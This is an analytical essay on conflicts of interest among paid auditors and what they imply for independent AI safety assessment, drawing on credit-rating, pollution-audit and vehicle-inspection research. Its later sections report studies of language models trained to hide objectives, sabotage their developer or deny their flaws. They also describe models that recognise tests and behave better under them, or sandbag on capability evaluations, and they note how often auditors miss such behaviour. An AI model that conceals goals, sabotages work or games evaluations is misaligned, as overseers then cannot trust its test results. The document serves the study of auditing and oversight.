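### Future earnings against a bribe

DeAngelo linked audit quality to the auditor's size, because a large firm caught covering for one client can lose the fees of many others. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out how large such future earnings must be to keep a certifier honest. In its model, a new seller arrives each period with a good of random quality, and a single certifier can either test it honestly for a fee or accept a bribe to declare it excellent.

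The numbers from the last example fit this model if testing costs nothing. At a fee of $25, the honest certifier earns $12.50 per period on average. Sellers with goods worth less than $50 don't pay for a test, and buyers pay them $25, the average value of uncertified goods. A false top certificate would raise the price to $100, so such a seller would pay a bribe of up to $75. Buyers discover the lie once they use the good, and nobody trusts the certifier again. A certifier that takes the bribe therefore gains $75 now and loses $12.50 in every later period. It stays honest only if it values a dollar next period at 86 cents or more today.

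In general, write p for the fee and c for the cost of a test, both as fractions of the value of the best good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next period, and λ the value to the certifier of each dollar that a seller spends on bribing it. (Favours in kind make λ less than 1.) The certifier stays honest if

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

The left side is the largest tempting bribe, and the right side is the value today of all future honest profit.

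Low fees are therefore a bad sign, because a certifier that earns little from honest work has little to lose. Strausz found that honesty can even require a fee above the one that would maximize a monopolist's profit. Splitting the market also makes honesty harder to sustain. If two certifiers share the business in the example, each stands to lose only $6.25 per period, and each stays honest only if it values next period's dollar at 92 cents or more. Strausz warned that the US law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal might backfire because it reduced what an honest auditor could expect to earn.

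The same logic explains why outside certifiers exist. A certifier that serves many producers and takes a bribe from one risks losing future fees from all of them, while a producer that vouches for itself risks only its own future sales. If tests cost nothing and bribes keep their full value, the formulas imply that at least three producers must use an outside certifier for it to be trusted in cases where their own word can't be. AI has more than three leading developers, but not many more, and an assessor may work for only one or two of them.

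Strausz's key assumption is that buyers detect every false certificate after using the good. AI assessment is far from meeting this assumption. A wrongly cleared model may cause no visible harm for years, and if it does, investigators may be unable to trace the harm to something the assessor saw. By a rough calculation, if buyers discovered only one lie in ten, the certifier's expected loss from lying would fall to a tenth, and it would stay honest only if it valued a dollar next period at more than 98 cents today.

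Rare failures create a second problem, even for an assessor nobody bribes. The survey *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes a model by Mariano in which a rating agency wants to look accurate but is unsure of its own information. If almost no projects fail, the agency ignores its private doubts and gives a good rating, since that will most likely match the outcome. An AI assessor that declares every model safe may likewise have an excellent record for a long time.

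### Where the rest of the income comes from

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a formal model to show that reputation keeps an opportunistic credit rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than the ratings in question. Agencies used to argue that they would never dare inflate a rating, because their reputation was at stake. In the model, some agencies are committed to telling the truth and others are opportunists, and the public can't tell which is which. An agency earns a fee only when it gives a good rating, and a better reputation lets it charge more. An opportunist therefore rates honestly at first, but if these ratings are a major source of its income, it becomes lax once its reputation is good enough to be worth exploiting.

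By this test, a large consulting firm that also assesses AI models is safer than a specialist that does nothing else, but only if a wrong clearance would endanger the firm's other income. Its banking clients might not care that it misjudged a model's biology skills, and if the developer also buys its other services, the extra income makes the firm more dependent on the developer. A good record is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because in this model the opportunist has one too. As a remedy, Mathis and colleagues favour a "platform-pays" model, in which the issuer would no longer pay the agency directly.

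Reputation also restrains auditors less in good times. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* presents a model in which rating agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom, and competition for analysts is one factor. AI assessors are working in a boom, and the developers they assess often want to hire their staff.

Cole and Cooley reach a less gloomy conclusion in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy. Much depends on why people want the rating. Jeon and Lovo contrast the usual view, that agencies sell credibility, with the view that they sell "regulatory licenses". When the law lets certain investors buy only highly rated bonds, a high rating is valuable even if nobody believes it. An AI law that required a certificate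 before release could likewise give assessors a product to sell whether or not anyone trusted their work.

### Shopping for a verdict

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a credit rating agency whose client can see the rating before deciding whether to buy it. The agency sets its fee, then studies the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer (the company selling the investment) pays only if it wants that rating published, so a bad rating earns the agency nothing. If the agency's information is unfavourable, it can still propose a good rating, but its reputation suffers if the investment then defaults.

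The agency therefore inflates the rating if its fee exceeds the expected loss. Suppose its information is right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults 25% of the time, and exposure would cost it $10 million. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million, or $2 million, so the agency would give a bad investment a good rating for any fee above that. Bolton and colleagues also found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for clients that bring them more business, and when more investors take ratings at face value.

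A second agency can make matters worse, because the issuer can publish the better of two ratings. Bolton and colleagues found that one truthful agency served investors better than two, though two truthful agencies were still better than one that inflated its ratings. In the model in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009), shopping inflates ratings even though every agency is unbiased, when assets are complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. For example, if honest assessors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a fault, a company that consults five and publishes the best verdict gets a wrong clearance 67% of the time, compared with 20% if it consults only one.

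AI models are about as complex as anything that people certify, and two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model, so developers could shop for a favorable verdict. The scarcity of assessors limits this for now. The assumption that fees depend on the verdict fits AI less well, since a contract can pay an assessor the same amount whatever it finds. The reward for a favorable verdict is then the next contract. The assumption of a trusting audience certainly holds, because few people who read that outsiders have tested a model can judge how good the tests were.

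Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies that work only in combination. If the client pays in advance, the agency no longer gains from giving a good rating, but the client can still withhold a bad one. If the agency must also publish every rating it produces, the client can no longer shop for a favorable one, and in the model this gives the best achievable outcome. But an agency that is paid in advance and faces no penalty for sloppy work may stop investing in accuracy, so someone has to check its methods.

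A company can also choose the body that sets or certifies a standard. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the sponsor of an idea chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they sympathize with it. Lerner and Tirole found that a sponsor with a weak proposal needs a demanding certifier's approval to persuade anyone, while a sponsor with an attractive proposal can choose a friendlier certifier and concede less to users.

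This is a problem for AI safety because the most capable model is likely to be both the most attractive to customers and the most dangerous, and its developer has the least need of a strict assessor's approval. The theory assumes that the sponsor can choose from a wide range of certifiers. A sponsor with few choices has to make more concessions than it would like, so a shortage of friendly standard setters would help the public. But developers can together set up a new standards body, which is easier than finding new experts to do the testing.

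### An assessor's choice in numbers

Suppose an assessor has tested a new AI model and concluded that the developer should hold it back under its own policy. The assessor can report this or clear the model. It keeps its current fee either way, so its choice depends on what happens afterwards.

If the auditor reports the problem, there is a 60% chance that the developer will not work with it again. The auditor would then lose $3 million in profit from later contracts. It would also lose early access to the developer's models, worth another $2 million because that access helps it publish research, attract staff and win grants. The expected cost of reporting is 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million.

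If the assessor clears the model, there is a 5% chance of a serious incident and, if one happens, a 40% chance that the public learns what the assessor had known. That gives a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost the assessor $20 million of business with other clients. The expected cost of a wrong clearance is only $0.4 million, so an assessor that cares only about money clears the model.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of wrong clearance | Cheaper choice |
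|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, pays and controls access | $3.0 million | $0.4 million | Clear |
| Developer chooses and controls access, but pays nothing | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | Clear |
| Third party assigns and pays, but developer controls access | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | Clear |
| Third party assigns, pays and guarantees access | $0 | $0.4 million | Report |

Without payment from the developer, an assessor would lose less than half as much by reporting, but it would make the same decision. An unpaid assessor still risks losing access worth $2 million. So does one paid by a third party, if the developer can respond to a harsh report by allowing fewer days, providing a weaker version of the model or not inviting the assessor back. Access therefore works as a form of payment, one that doesn't appear in the assessor's accounts and that remains even under a rule that assessors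 must have no financial interest in the developer.

In the last arrangement the assessor reports, but by a margin of only $0.4 million, which a well-paid job offer to its director could outweigh. Raising the chance of exposure widens that margin. If the third party also re-tests one in ten of the models that assessors clear, and always finds the fault, the chance of exposure rises from 2% to about 12% and the expected cost of a wrong clearance rises to about $2.4 million. That is enough to make an assessor report if it has only its access to lose, but not if it also depends on the developer for contracts. Without re-testing, the assessor in the first arrangement would report only if it had at least $150 million of reputation at stake, which is more than a small organization has to lose.

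Many real assessors would report the problem anyway, out of conviction. But conviction can also lead an assessor to soften this year's findings, if they believe that continued access will let them prevent a worse disaster next year. The evidence is often ambiguous enough that they can do this without lying outright.

US lawmakers considered a version of the third arrangement for credit ratings. As Jeon and Lovo explain, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the financial regulator to consider a board that would choose the agency for each new structured product, such as a bond backed by a pool of mortgages, while the issuer kept paying. This would weaken the agency's reason to please the issuer and give small agencies a chance to build a track record. But an issuer that disliked the first rating could still seek more.

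### Paying auditors to find faults

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that if a government tries to improve AI audits by rewarding auditors for each unsafe company they catch, the market can end up with no good auditors. They added auditors to the kind of race that Han and colleagues had studied, in which companies go faster by skipping safety precautions.

The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and a government that requires companies to use an auditor but can't tell high-quality auditors from low-quality ones. Auditors move first. A high-quality auditor invests in tools and staff, loses 1 unit per company without government support, and detects unsafe behaviour 60% of the time. A low-quality auditor breaks even and detects nothing. Companies see which kind they face, then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality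 auditor. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, auditors and companies copy the peers that earn most.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 units per company. Under "Bounty Incentives" it pays an auditor for catching an unsafe company. Under "Vigilant Incentives" it pays every auditor, but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Their payoff formulas give these earnings for an auditor:

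| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, the low-quality auditor earns more in every row. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 3 units, a high-quality auditor would earn 0.8 while companies were always unsafe. But companies learn to act safely when they face a high-quality auditor, which then has nothing to catch and loses 1. Auditors then stop investing in quality, and companies become unsafe again. In the simulations, no auditor invested in quality in the long run, and the companies behaved as they would have with no auditors.

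The vigilant scheme pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies are safe only under a high-quality auditor, that auditor keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a low-quality one loses the payment and earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is 1 unit here. Because the government can take the payment back, it works rather like one of Williamson's hostages. In the simulations, many auditors became high-quality and companies behaved more safely, though not all of them did. One reason, shown in the top row, is that when companies are safe regardless of who audits them, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so auditors grow complacent and some unsafe behaviour returns.

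A later version, *Both eyes open* (2024), which calls the bounties "Adversarial Incentives", tested mixtures of the two schemes. Bounties destabilized the market when they made up 20% of payments, but did little damage at 10%. Bounties need not be explicit. If clients or governments judge assessors by how many problems they find, an assessor whose presence keeps developers careful will look useless and may be tempted to exaggerate what it finds.

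The vigilant scheme depends on assumptions that hold only partly for AI assessment. The government must be able to discover what auditors missed, so it must monitor AI companies itself. If it discovered only some failures, low-quality auditors would keep part of the money and the payment would have to be larger. Fining negligent auditors can also drive out low-quality work, but good auditors may leave the market too if they fear fines for faults that nobody could have found.

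The small number of companies that train the most capable models also weakens the scheme. When Bova and colleagues cut the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to 10, the companies behaved more erratically, and fewer auditors invested in quality at the levels of risk where it was most needed. They concluded that auditing might no longer be enough protection in that case. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, though they expected it would if the model included competition between auditors.

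The model also leaves out payments from AI companies to their auditors. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that if being first to market is worth enough, a company could offer its auditor more for approval than the government offers for vigilance. In the earlier example, the government's payment would have to be worth more to the auditor than the contracts and access that a developer can withhold.

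## Controlled experiments on auditors' honesty and on what AI audits detect

DeAngelo defines an audit's quality as the chance that the auditor both finds a fault and reports it. Experimenters have mostly studied finding and reporting separately. The best evidence on reporting comes from pollution control and accounting. The evidence on finding comes largely from AI, where researchers hide flaws in models or research projects and ask auditors to look for them.

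### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chooses and pays its audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and send their report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

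Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to have these audits. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
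- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

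Duflo and colleagues also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old rules, and found that auditors there often reported pollution as lower than it was. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The re-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as compliant was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-checks.

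The new rules cut this false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, where the re-checks found 14%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

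About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. Those plants were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. So honest reports changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely. An AI developer that faces no consequence for a bad audit is in much the same position as the mildly polluting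 plants, which reduced their pollution little even when audits were honest.

### Why the trial can't say which reform worked

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, so the trial measures only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant.

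Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the treated plants fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. This comparison is not randomized, so something else may have changed at the same time. Under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately after a recent surprise re-check at one of their client plants, which suggests that the risk of a re-check matters on its own.

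The Gujarat trial tested several reforms together, so it would be a mistake to cite it in support of any single reform for AI. For example, a fund that paid assessors while developers still chose them and nobody repeated the tests would be very different from the system that worked. The trial also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

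### Bias without a bribe

Many auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers, but even a conscientious auditor's judgement may become biased towards whoever hired them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounts complied with them. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor.

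Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference is only eight points, though that is over a third more approvals, and it is a single result that only modestly exceeds the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the auditors had very little reason to be biased. They had no real client and no fee at stake, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction, and several worried that its fate reflected badly on them. A real client and contract might well have a larger effect.

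Moore and colleagues then tested whether people can switch off such a bias. They recruited members of the public to play the buyer and seller of a fictitious company, each with an agent who gave advice on the price. Afterwards the agents privately estimated the company's true value, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Whether an agent had a flat fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business made no significant difference. The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but the effects they admitted to would explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap. There was also a clear gap in a further experiment, in which every agent had a flat fee. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million on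 average, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but this difference could be due to chance.

These agents were advocates before they were judges, so they are more like a consulting firm that both advises and assesses a developer than a firm that only assesses. Still, the results suggest that changing auditors' pay may not be enough to fix auditing, because people can't respond to a penalty for a bias they don't notice.

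Incentives did work in Gujarat, probably because a pollution reading is a number that a second team can check within days. Whether accounts comply with an ambiguous rule is a matter of opinion. AI assessment involves both kinds of work. A model's score on a fixed set of questions is like a pollution reading, and re-checks could probably keep assessors honest about it. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" is more like the accounting cases. On such questions, an assessor who thought of the developer as their client might lean towards it even if a neutral fund paid the bill.

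### Searching models for planted flaws

Even an honest auditor can miss a flaw, so researchers test what auditors detect with blind auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a language model and another tries to identify it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had learned to pursue high marks from the system that graded it during training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and further training had taught it to conceal this goal. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer can. A team that succeeded had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho point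 out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). With only four teams, the difference in results could partly reflect skill or luck.

Goyal and colleagues studied access more systematically by training small neural networks to act as auditors, each with a different amount of access, data and computing power. For estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently, extra data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive in another task, where a dishonest developer sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The models audited in these two tasks were tiny by current standards, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to larger ones. Still, it seems plausible that an assessor who can trust the developer to pass on the model's real answers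 can learn a lot from those answers alone, and needs deeper access most when the developer may be cheating.

Since 2025, AI agents have taken over much of the searching. By July of that year, an agent described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could find seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. The agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results. He sorted all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

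The agent's summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements that the model intended to sabotage Anthropic, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

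*AuditBench* used harder targets. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal activity were less effective, and some did worse than conversation alone.

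Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and then been explicitly penalised for confessing. An assessor who had practised only on the first group would badly overestimate their skill. Some behaviours were also hard to find because they depended on who was asking. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely noticed this without extra tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old, so a current model would probably do better.

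### Searching research records for sabotage

An assessor who reviews a developer's risk report has to judge the research behind it as well as the model. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can detect sabotage in such research. A human researcher stood in for a future AI system trying to mislead its developer. The researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to change the main conclusion. Then 25 auditors performed 104 audits. In each audit, the auditor had the full record of one project, could use AI models and run new experiments, and had 90 minutes to work.

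Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the auditors would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and the difference could be luck. On average, they fully identified a given act of sabotage only 17% of the time. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none of the five noticed two others.

False alarms were common too. A cut-off that caught 51% of the sabotaged projects also flagged 31% of the honest ones. If one project in a hundred were sabotaged, about 98% of the alarms would be false. A developer could then reasonably dismiss most alarms, including the true ones.

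The best AI models probably did better than the human auditors, even though the models could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked the sabotaged project higher 73% of the time and fully identified 32% of the sabotage. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 74% and 26%. Shenoy and colleagues had too few projects to rule out that these leads over the human auditors were due to chance. Combining audits also helped. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, a single human audit scored 22% on average, the better of two scored 34%, and all the human audits of a project together scored 47%. The combined scores assume that someone sees every report, which assessor shopping would prevent, and can pick out the right diagnosis from several conflicting ones.

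The test was in some ways harder for the auditors than real work would be. The saboteur knew the honest result before starting, and the auditors had only 90 minutes to review a project that may have taken over a week. But the auditors also knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, an advantage that real assessors lack.

### Models that recognise a test

Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day, but the re-checks were unannounced. Surprise tests are harder to run on an AI model, because it may detect from a task's content that it is being tested. A model with this ability, known as evaluation awareness, may behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

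*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often realised that researchers were testing it and told them it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when the model was set to reason at length, according to the news site Forkast. The real rate may be higher, since a model could recognise a test without showing it.

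Good results are hard to interpret when a model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will act on targets it doesn't have permission to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could score zero because it has learned to respect limits or because it respects them whenever it suspects a test. Six days after publishing its technical report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be weighed alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, according to its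 system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

People who work on these tests disagree about how serious this problem is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to generalize beyond the settings tested. But he also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors looking for this behavior judged only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after a second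 attempt.

Tests based on real use should be harder for a model to recognise. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of how Anthropic's staff use Claude, partly to see whether the agent could invent similarly realistic situations. An outside assessor would have to get such records from the developer, so a model's ability to recognise tests makes the assessor more dependent on the developer's cooperation.

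### What a re-check can't settle

In Gujarat, re-checks could settle who was right because the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant and the colleges measured it at the same outlet with the same methods. Dangerous capabilities in AI models can seldom be checked this way, and even a simple test score can be ambiguous. OpenAI's models refuse some questions about dangerous subjects, which can make them look less capable than they are, so the company counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. The review *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* tentatively attributes the few large jumps in Astra's scores to this adjustment, and it leaves open where the threshold for the most dangerous level should be. Two competent assessors who treated refusals differently could get quite different scores from the same model, and a third test would not show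 which of them was right about the danger.

The auditing games have a different weakness, because researchers planted the flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that arise more diffusely in ordinary training. But they also trained their models not to confess, and a natural flaw might not be concealed in this way. So the chance of catching a real flaw could be higher or lower than the 58% success rate on planted ones.

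Planted flaws might be more useful for checking the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an auditor secretly changes the thing being audited and sees whether the auditor reports the change. A government or a central fund could occasionally give AI assessors a doctored model and cut the pay of those who miss the flaw or keep quiet about it. This would serve a similar purpose to the surprise visits in Gujarat in a field where nobody can simply repeat the measurement, but it would test only for the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

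## Field data from industries with paid auditors and voluntary standards

Randomized trials like the one in Gujarat are rare. Most evidence about paid assessors comes from ordinary business records, such as bond ratings, car inspections and factory audits. Nobody assigned these assessors at random, so the reliability of each study depends on how good a comparison was available.

### Who pays

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's, one of the two main American agencies, began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. The other, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did not switch from charging investors to charging issuers until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the same bond a higher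 rating than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. It occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the bond probably brought in a higher fee or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. A general loosening of S&P's standards would not produce that pattern. Still, the evidence comes from one switch by one agency, and the comparison with Moody's shows only that S&P came to behave like an agency paid by issuers. It doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate.

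Factory audits provide a second test. Many brands require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and hire auditing firms to check. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, used records from one of the largest such firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9 when the factory or its agent paid, about 8% fewer.

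Nobody counted the violations independently, so some of that drop could reflect fewer actual violations. The brands usually decided who would pay for an audit. People at the auditing firm said that this decision did not depend on a factory's record, but Short and colleagues could not rule out some hidden difference between factories with different payers.

Both effects are in the direction theory predicts, and both are modest. The improvement in Gujarat looks much larger, but the measures are too different for an exact comparison, and the reforms there changed more than who paid the auditors. So the field data give little reason to think that changing who pays would be enough by itself.

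The new payer's interests also matter. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants a high yield may also want a generous rating. Similarly, a hospital that needs an AI safety certificate to satisfy its insurer might be as happy with a lenient assessor as the developer is.

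Charging users is also difficult because they can share what they buy with people who haven't paid. Credit rating agencies originally sold ratings to investors, but switched to charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying spread (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). A safety verdict on an AI model would be at least as easy to pass on, and it would be of little use to the public if subscribers had to keep it secret.

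### Familiar clients and different auditors

Auditors also seem to go easier on clients they know. In the factory data, a team that included someone who had audited the factory before reported about 4% fewer violations. Short and colleagues allowed for how many audits each factory had already had, so the difference is not simply due to factories improving between audits. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may recheck the problems they found last time and miss new ones.

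Credit ratings show a similar pattern, and they can be checked against later defaults. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have partly accounted for this, since they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

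The factory data suggest that rotating auditors brings only a limited gain, and Gujarat's three-year limit had not kept its auditors honest. Training and the make-up of the team mattered about as much as familiarity or payment. Teams with both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. A factory's score therefore depends partly on who visits. Without bribing anyone, an AI developer could exploit such differences if it learned which assessors tended to find fewer problems.

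A count of violations can also miss a deadly one. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows that the standard forbids.

### Competition among assessors

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee. Owners of one popular model spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used data from 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007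 to 2010 to study whether garages with more rivals nearby pass more cars.

With the fullest set of controls, each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, each extra rival lets through roughly one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail. The effect was stronger among new garages, which have few regular customers and often close. It appeared even though the state audited every facility at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences that year.

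Bennett and colleagues could not re-test the cars, so they inferred leniency from the pass rates. Two further comparisons support the inference. Some facilities test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had a larger effect on older models, for which the rules made it easier to pass a faulty car by erasing its stored fault codes.

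Tightening a standard may achieve less than expected if assessors can manipulate the results. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, examines what happened when a state lowered its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles that the change should have put at risk of failing passed immediately after it took effect.

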